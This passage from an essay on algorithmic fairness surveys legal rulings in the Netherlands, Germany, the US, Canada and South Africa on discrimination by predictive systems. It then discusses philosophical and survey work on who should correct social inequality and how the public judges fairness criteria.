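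Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, took the results to the Institute. It held that the results created a presumption of indirect sex discrimination, which Facebook's owner, Meta, had failed to rebut. Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, describes the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*. Meta had a duty of care to monitor how far its algorithm promoted stereotypes and to neutralise the effect, and it had not shown that it met this duty. Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* reports the Institute's finding that Facebook mainly showed "typically female professions" to women.

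The algorithm learns from what users click. If women click less often on advertisements for mechanics, a model that predicted clicks perfectly would show them fewer of these advertisements and satisfy every bias-preserving metric. The Institute nevertheless expected Meta to correct for the pattern. Of these European rulings, this one comes closest to the position of Wachter and colleagues, but it has limited force because the Institute's rulings do not bind the parties.

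A claimant who establishes a presumption of discrimination can still lose. In 2022, the same institute found preliminary evidence that exam software had discriminated against a Dutch student whose face it often failed to detect, apparently because of her dark skin. Weerts and colleagues use this interim ruling to show how a claimant can shift the burden of proof. In its final ruling in 2023, the institute accepted the university's evidence that the software had not disadvantaged her, but criticised how the university had handled her complaint.

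### Germany's reform

Germany is revising its General Equal Treatment Act (AGG) twenty years after passing it. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2026), aims to protect victims better and make their rights easier to enforce. On 12 June 2026, the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, complained that the Act deals inadequately with algorithmic discrimination and does not define it. It asked for a study of further changes, such as easier rules of proof.

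The Bundesregierung (2026) replied that the Act is technology-neutral, so an unjustified disadvantage is unlawful whether a person or an AI system causes it. It accepted that people usually don't know how a system works and so cannot fully prove their case. But courts already make the better-informed party explain itself in comparable disputes, and the government wants to see how they apply this to algorithms before changing the rules of proof. It also pointed to the EU data protection right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions.

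The government is right that the existing ban covers algorithms. Its reply on proof is weaker, because the courts can develop their approach only if people sue, and someone who never saw a job advertisement does not know they might have a claim. Lorch and Streitbörger (2026), in *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern*, criticise the bill for leaving out algorithmic discrimination. One of their examples is a delivery service that locked a Black rider out of his work account because its identity check did not recognise his face.

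According to a motion before the Deutscher Bundestag, the German parliament, the Act also does not fully cover the state's own conduct, and people who sue the state under other rules usually bear the whole burden of proof. A rider locked out of an app may therefore have better protection than someone whom a welfare office wrongly flags. In *Der lange Weg zu einem wirksamen Diskriminierungsschutz*, von Stosch (2026) reports that parliament's legal affairs committee held a hearing on the bill on 5 October, and thinks the draft only partly achieves its aims.

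### Intent and effects in the United States

American law makes a similar distinction with different consequences. *Disparate treatment* is intentional discrimination, which includes openly using race in a decision, even for a benign reason. *Disparate impact* covers neutral practices that have unequal effects. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about a power company that required a high school diploma and test scores for jobs that people could do well without them. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991.

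Federal guidelines treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. In the hiring example, the employer selects 2.3% of Black applicants and 15.9% of white applicants, a ratio of about 14%. The employer must then show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity, which it likely can if the test is accurate. The applicants can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity that the employer refuses to adopt, so the case would probably depend on whether such an alternative exists. Research on equally accurate models with smaller disparities therefore matters to lawyers.

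The doctrine does not extend to every decision. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that unequal effects alone do not violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Therefore, a defendant who argues that a court's risk score, though accurate, perpetuates racial inequality has no constitutional claim without proof of intent to discriminate.

Correcting the disparity may be unlawful too. The 1991 statute forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race, which rules out both the 50-point bonus and the rank-within-group rule in hiring. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong basis for believing it would otherwise have lost a disparate-impact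 case. But the Court allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair chance.

*SFFA v. Harvard* (2023) extended the limits to university admissions. The Supreme Court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It found that the universities' goals were too vague for courts to measure, and that their programmes relied on stereotypes, disadvantaged some applicants because of their race, and had no end point. It also held that remedying general societal discrimination does not justify using race. A university may still consider an applicant's account of how race has affected their life, if it judges the applicant as an individual.

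*SFFA* is a serious obstacle to using race in a model to pursue substantive equality, since an algorithm that adds points for being Black does what the Court prohibited. The ruling does not stop a university from giving weight to poverty or an underfunded school, and it did not concern auditing. A developer who measures racial disparities and then picks the less unequal of two equally accurate models has not given any applicant a different score because of race. The ruling did not settle whether courts would accept that distinction.

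### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. According to the order, such liability threatens merit because it pushes employers to consider race to avoid being sued. The order told agencies to give enforcement low priority and review existing regulations and cases.

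An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so rejected applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims against employers. Federal agencies, however, have pulled back from enforcing disparate-impact rules. In September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates job discrimination, moved to close complaints based only on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding, which include many police forces and courts. A 2001 Supreme Court decision had already stopped private individuals from suing under those rules, leaving federal enforcement as the main way to apply them.

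Colorado's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act took the opposite approach, requiring developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It defined such discrimination to include unlawful differential impact as well as unlawful differential treatment. Users had to assess a system's effects, tell people about adverse decisions and offer an appeal, with human review where feasible. The Act also exempted systems used only to widen a pool of applicants in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, an unusually explicit allowance for pursuing substantive equality.

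These duties were to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed them to 30 June 2026, leaving time to try again in the next session. The 2024 text is therefore not a reliable guide to what Colorado now requires. In December 2025, a second executive order singled out the Act as a law that might force AI models to produce false results to avoid a differential impact. That objection assumes that an accurate result cannot be discriminatory, an assumption the perfect-predictor argument challenges.

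### The case against Workday

Private lawsuits matter more when agencies withdraw. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday systems, all without success. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

Workday argued that employers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. She reasoned that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated rejecting candidates to its software. Without such liability, companies could escape the law by handing their screening to a supplier. The decision lets applicants challenge the screening tool itself, which matters in markets where many employers share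 one.

In May 2025, the judge let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over whom Workday's tools had screened out since September 2020. She found their claims similar enough to pursue together but did not decide whether the software discriminates. The age claim also has a weaker legal basis than a race claim. An employer can defend a practice that disadvantages older workers by showing that the practice relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity. Two federal appeals courts outside California have held that the age statute's disparate-impact provision does not protect job applicants at all.

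### Risk tools and Indigenous prisoners in Canada

Canada's equality guarantee, which MacKinnon took as a model, goes further than American law. It covers unintended discrimination, and the Charter of Rights and Freedoms expressly permits programmes that improve the conditions of disadvantaged groups. In *Fraser v. Canada* (2020), the Supreme Court upheld a claim by policewomen who had shared jobs while raising children and lost pension benefits as a result. The pension rule was neutral, but it reinforced women's long-standing disadvantage.

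The Court's main ruling on predictive tools did not rest on that guarantee. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five psychological and statistical tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Developers had tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people. Ewert argued that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous prisoners, even though the scores could affect a prisoner's security level and parole.

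In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the prison service had broken its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. The service had known for years of concerns about its risk assessment tools but had not investigated them. To keep using the tools, it had to research whether they were less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, and depending on the results it might have to change or abandon them.

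Ewert lost his equality claim because he had not proved that the tools overstated Indigenous prisoners' risk or led to harsher treatment. The judges still used substantive equality to interpret the statute. They reasoned that because Indigenous people face discrimination in the justice system, the prison service could not assume that treating all prisoners the same would be fair. But the remedy was closer to formal fairness. A tool that predicted reoffending equally well for everyone would satisfy the duty of accuracy, even if its use kept more Indigenous prisoners in high security because colonial policies had raised their risk.

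The Court has since also limited the equality guarantee. In *R v. Sharma* (2022), a five-to-four majority held that the state has no general duty to remedy social inequality, and that a claimant must show that the challenged law created or contributed to a disproportionate impact. An Indigenous prisoner with an accurate but high score would probably have to show what the tool added to an existing disadvantage.

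### Automated vetting of grants in South Africa

South Africa's constitution comes closest to making substantive equality an explicit legal aim. It bans unfair discrimination, direct or indirect, and states that equality includes the full and equal enjoyment of rights. The Constitutional Court held in *Minister of Finance v. Van Heerden* (2004) that measures to advance people disadvantaged by past discrimination are part of equality and not an exception to it. Such a measure must target disadvantaged people, be designed to advance them, and promote equality. A South African university would therefore find separate cut-offs much easier to defend than an American one would.

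South Africa's leading case on automated decisions was decided on rights other than equality. It concerned the Social Relief of Distress grant, a small monthly payment that the government introduced during the coronavirus pandemic for adults with almost no income. People had to apply online. The social security agency then automatically checked government databases and applicants' bank accounts, and refused anyone who seemed to receive more than 624 rand a month. Money from a relative could count as income, and people who appealed could not submit new evidence to correct a mistake.

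The Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules. On 23 January 2025, the High Court in Pretoria ruled in their favour on the online-only applications, the automated checks, the broad definition of income and the restricted appeals. Its decision rested mainly on the constitutional right to social assistance and on whether the rules were rational and reasonable, which is closer to administrative fairness than to equality. The government said it would appeal.

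This route was easier for the claimants because they did not need to compare error rates between racial groups or prove that the system disadvantaged one of them. They only had to show that the procedure excluded eligible people and gave them no proper way to correct the record. An equality claim would have required group-level evidence that probably only the agency held.

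## Who should correct social inequality, and who decides?

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer, 2025) describes a bank whose algorithm approves fewer loans to an ethnic minority. The gap disappears among applicants with the same income, assets, education and credit history. But discrimination in schools, housing and work has left the minority worse off on these measures, so its members are less likely to repay. People who think this society is unjust can still disagree about whether the bank has to correct the injustice.

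### Dividing the work

One view is that the bank should assess applicants accurately and the government should redistribute. Hinsch similarly distinguishes fair procedures from just distribution. Kaplow and Shavell's *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax* supports this division on efficiency grounds, arguing that a government should redistribute income through taxes and transfers rather than through legal rules. Both methods discourage work, because people keep less of what they earn, but a legal rule designed to redistribute also makes the activity it governs less efficient.

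Suppose a law makes banks charge each borrower an extra $10 a year per $1,000 of income and use the money for loans to people who are unlikely to repay. Borrowers would have the same incentive to earn less as under a 1% income tax, and the law would also produce bad loans. In the earlier lending example, the bank's ten riskiest loans under demographic parity cost it an expected $25,000 and lowered the borrowers' credit scores on average. With the same $25,000, a government could have given each of the ten borrowers $2,500 without damaging their credit.

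The work can also be divided inside an institution. Gans (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, wants developers to predict as accurately as they can, and decision-makers to pursue equity by openly setting a threshold for each group. Drawing on work by Rambachan and others, he splits the gap between two groups' average predictions into three parts:

gap in predictions = gap in base rates + gap from measurement error + gap from estimation error

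Suppose the predicted default rates of two groups differ by 12 percentage points. Five points reflect a real difference, four come from faulty records, and three come from too little data on the minority. Better records and more data can remove seven points. Whether to offset the other five is a question of values, and Gans thinks somebody should answer it in public instead of hiding the answer in a model.

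Separate thresholds are useful only if the law allows them and the people who set them want more equality. US law, for example, bars employers from using different thresholds by race.

### When public policy does not redistribute

Even if taxes are the better tool, a government may not use them. *Redistribution with Political Constraints* (Weisbach, 2024) explains that the economists' result assumes the government will adjust taxes and transfers to offset a legal rule's effects on income distribution. Critics doubt that this is politically possible. *Redistribution For Realists* (Liscow, 2022) accepts the theory but argues that it fails in practice, because many people who are reluctant to redistribute through taxes are willing to pay for necessities such as transport, food and housing. *When Should the Legal System Help Redistribute Income?* (Goldin and Liscow, 2026) adds that political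 and institutional conditions can make redistribution through legal rules more or less desirable.

This weakens the bank's defence, since it can't point rejected applicants to a remedy that doesn't exist. But that doesn't mean the bank should approve their loans. Liscow's examples are mostly things that governments provide, so they make a more direct case for public housing than for risky private lending. A bank that acted alone might also lose business, like Hellman's insurer, so a rule for all lenders or a public guarantee for some loans would work better.

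Even if taxes were generous, the efficiency argument would still be limited because it treats inequality as a difference in income, while MacKinnon and Anderson are also concerned with status and power. A cash transfer would help a rejected university applicant pay the rent, but it would not change who becomes a judge. If Kasy is right that the usual definitions of bias take the decision-maker's goal, such as profit, for granted, then "accurate standards" are not neutral either.

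### When the state makes the decision

A welfare office is part of the government, so it cannot as easily say that correcting inequality is the government's job. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022) distinguishes the fairness of a prediction from the justice of the decision when public resources are scarce. Even if Wisconsin's education department had predicted graduation equally well for every group, it would still have had to decide which children to help first.

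The state may also have caused the inequality. Where officials supported redlining or segregated schools, the state already has a duty to repair the harm, on the ordinary principle that people should repair the harm they cause. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that even libertarians, who accept most unequal outcomes, tend to regard taxes for welfare programmes as unjust takings, so they should also condemn inequality that results from how the state hands out the money.

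Officials have different jobs. A judge can't fund schools, and voters may not want every caseworker to apply a personal theory of justice. This division of roles limits what each official may do, but it doesn't reduce what the state as a whole owes. A caseworker who sees a model repeating an old injustice can report it to the people who set the office's rules and budget.

### Responsibility without blame

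The discussion so far has assumed that responsibility belongs either to the bank or to the government. Iris Marion Young's *social connection model* spreads it more widely. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, explain the model through Young's example of Sandy, a mother who becomes homeless although no landlord has mistreated her and no law keeps her out of any neighbourhood.

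On the usual *liability model*, people are responsible for a harm if they had enough control over what happened and knew what they were doing. Sandy's landlord may not meet either condition. Young argues that everyone whose actions help sustain an unjust structure still shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility concerns the future and carries no blame, and people can only fulfil it by acting together. Young did not want to replace the liability model, so a landlord who cheated Sandy would still be at fault.

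Lin and Chen apply this to AI in health care. In the United States, cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, receives 3.4 times as much research funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, a similarly severe disease that mostly affects Black people. Most of the medical data used to train algorithms comes from California, Massachusetts and New York. A developer who picks a well-funded problem with plenty of data may do nothing wrong and still build something that mainly helps people who already get good care. So many people and technologies contribute to the result that it is often impossible to find one person who controlled it. Lin and Chen conclude that nearly everyone involved shares responsibility, from executives and engineers to governments and ordinary users.

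People do not all have to do the same thing. Young's guide to who should do what has four considerations, which would apply to the bank as follows:

| Consideration | Who it might point to | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change the structure | Bank directors and regulators | Change lending rules for the whole industry |
| Privilege under the present structure | Customers who get cheap loans | Use their money and time to support reform |
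| Interest in change | Rejected applicants | Explain how the rules affect them |
| Collective ability | Unions and professional associations | Organise their members |

Lin and Chen also describe what developers can do about an injustice they did not cause. Patients of color and patients with lower incomes report more knee pain than doctors' readings of their X-rays would suggest. Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict the pain patients reported instead of the doctors' readings. The model used signs in the X-rays that accounted for much more of the difference in pain than the doctors' readings did. Doctors had missed these signs because they followed guidelines developed decades earlier, mostly from white British patients.

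The social connection model allows the work to be divided. A bank could leave its credit scores alone and campaign for better public housing. But if the bank can choose its own contribution, it can choose a cheap one, and it is hard to say when the bank has done too little. Lin and Chen acknowledge that critics find the model vague about what counts as a connection and what shared responsibility requires. Martha Nussbaum has also questioned Young's claim that the model involves no blame. If the bank has known about the problem for ten years and done nothing, it seems reasonable to blame it for that inaction. Hellman's duty not to compound injustice is narrower but more definite, since it gives the bank a reason to reconsider the particular loan it is about to refuse.

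### The public-justification objection

Muralidharan and colleagues object to a different step in the critics' argument. Calling an algorithm biased usually means demanding that somebody fix it or stop using it. They think people may make such demands through laws, official guidelines or activism only if nobody could reasonably reject the demands, because otherwise they are pushing others around. Disagreement counts as reasonable only if it would persist even when both sides reasoned perfectly, had equally good evidence and had adequate moral motivation.

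They argue that common accounts of algorithmic bias rely on two claims that fail this test. One is egalitarianism, the view that inequality is bad in itself. Suppose human graders detect 90% of serious cases of a diabetic eye disease, and a new algorithm detects 97% in a minority group and 100% in everyone else. An egalitarian has some reason to object because the algorithm creates a gap. Someone who thinks justice requires only that everyone has enough could find nothing wrong with it, since both groups get better care than before.

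The other claim, that anyone who contributes to structural injustice acts wrongly, seems too broad. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine that the singer Taylor Swift owes some of her success to racism and other prejudices, and that each ticket she sells adds to unjust inequality. Selling tickets still seems permissible, even if the government should tax the proceeds.

Muralidharan and colleagues then add workplace discrimination to the medical example. It has pushed many members of the minority into insecure jobs, so they can't afford time off for eye screening, and the minority makes up only 7.3% of referrals to specialists. With the algorithm, that share falls to 7.1%, even though referrals rise for both groups. For every 1,000 patients whom graders used to refer, minority referrals rise from 73 to about 79 and other referrals from 927 to 1,030. They think one can reasonably deny that a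 clinic does wrong by using the algorithm, because a diagnostic tool is not meant to solve workplace discrimination.

They propose that an algorithm is biased against a group only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is less accurate for that group than for others.
2. Using it leads to a distribution that is unjust even by the most permissive reasonable theory of justice.
3. Nobody could reasonably deny that this happened because the users failed to meet their responsibilities.

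An eye test that detected only 89% of cases in the minority would qualify, because doctors already detect 90% and a doctor who used the test for those patients would give them substandard care. The bank's algorithm would not qualify if it predicted repayment equally well for both groups, and no perfect predictor could qualify.

The accuracy condition seems too strict even for its authors' purposes, because they want their account to cover the literacy tests that American officials used to stop Black people from voting. Such a test could measure reading equally accurately for everyone and still be used to exclude people by race.

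The best reply applies the same principle to the organisations making the decisions. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) argues that organisations that use algorithms to make decisions about people must justify those decisions by standards that all reasonable people can accept. A bank that refuses someone a loan also exercises power, so it can't demand a justification from its critics without offering one itself. Binns suggests that the shared standards might include equality of opportunity and a just distribution of income and wealth.

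This challenges the idea that the least demanding theory should win when people disagree. It doesn't settle the matter in the egalitarians' favour, though, because people who endorse "equality of opportunity" can mean either a fair contest or fair life chances. A bank could answer the challenge by saying that refusing a loan is different from giving an order, since nobody has a right to its money, but a court that jails someone could not. The public-justification objection is therefore a much weaker defence of pretrial detention than of private lending.

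### What people consider fair

Surveys can show where people disagree, but not which disagreements are reasonable. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 Americans, one about hiring and one about bail. Participants read about an algorithm that treated similar people alike, one that favoured historically marginalised groups, one that favoured privileged groups, or one described without saying how it treated groups.

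Participants of all political views and backgrounds liked equal treatment and disliked favouring the privileged, but they disagreed about favouring the marginalised. In the hiring experiment, liberals rated the algorithm that favoured the marginalised about as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives rated it as badly as the one that favoured the privileged. In the bail experiment, opinions differed more clearly by race, with white participants more negative about favouring the marginalised. Some participants read that hiring or bail decisions had long been unjust, but this had no significant effect on their ratings. The text did not specify a group or injustice, so more specific evidence might have been more persuasive.

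Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, wanted to know how people judge fairness when groups have different base rates. They worried that base rates would confuse participants, so they used differences in accuracy instead. Participants imagined a system that detects cancer in two groups, Race A and Race B. Each of 28 questions gave a different combination of separate models' accuracy for the two groups and the amount of training data for each. For example, the separate models might be 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible joint models from 1 to 7.

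| Joint model | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Match the better result | 88% | 88% |
| Meet at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Keep the difference | 88% | 78% |

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred equal accuracy in the joint model. With no information about the separate models, they preferred the first option. But when the separate models differed by ten points, participants rated keeping the difference highest on average. They rated it clearly above meeting at the average, though its lead over the first option was less certain. Participants also considered why the groups differed. When the group with less data did worse, they had no significant preference among the three options. They favoured keeping the difference more clearly when the group with more data did worse, since a shortage of data couldn't explain that.

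The first option helps Race B without making Race A worse off, so it is odd that anyone would rate the third option above it. Tong and colleagues suggest that people judged each joint model against the figures they had seen first. Some may also have doubted that the better model was possible.

The sample was small and unusual. Tong and colleagues recruited through university mailing lists, student housing and data science groups. Of the 380 people who began the survey between November 2023 and January 2024, they kept 85 after removing incomplete and inconsistent responses, and 52 of those 85 rated their knowledge of machine learning above the middle of the scale. Race A and Race B also had no history, so the results don't show what people think about differences caused by injustice.

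### Choosing a metric, or no model

If people disagree about fairness, an institution could let the public decide. Lin and Chen want marginalised groups to help choose which problems developers work on, and a wider range of people to help choose how to measure a model's performance. One way to consult the public is a *deliberative minipublic*, a group of citizens that resembles the population and has time to study an issue before giving its views. Organisers have held hundreds of these, including some on AI.

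A minipublic could choose between fairness criteria without learning the algebra. In the earlier two-group example, developers could make the false positive rates equal at the same precision, but the model would then miss 81% of the people in group a who would have the outcome. Citizens could discuss whether those misses are worse than the extra wrong flags, first if a flag means jail and then if it means a place in a support programme.

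A group that resembled the American population might reach a decision that disappoints critics of formal fairness. It would have a white majority, and the white participants in the bail experiment rated favouring marginalised defendants as badly as favouring privileged ones. Organisers could reserve extra seats for marginalised groups, but they would first have to decide which groups those are. Lima and colleagues' participants disagreed about this too, with liberals more likely than conservatives to name racial minorities in both experiments.

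It also matters when the public gets to decide. Gans thinks openly chosen thresholds leave room for democratic input, but by the time people discuss thresholds, the institution has usually already decided to use a model. Lin and Chen think the right choice in some areas may be not to build a model. Amsterdam stopped Smart Check only after paying to build it and trying it on real applicants. If the city had asked a minipublic in 2019 whether to build Smart Check, the members could have compared it with other uses for the money, such as training caseworkers or helping applicants fill in the forms correctly.
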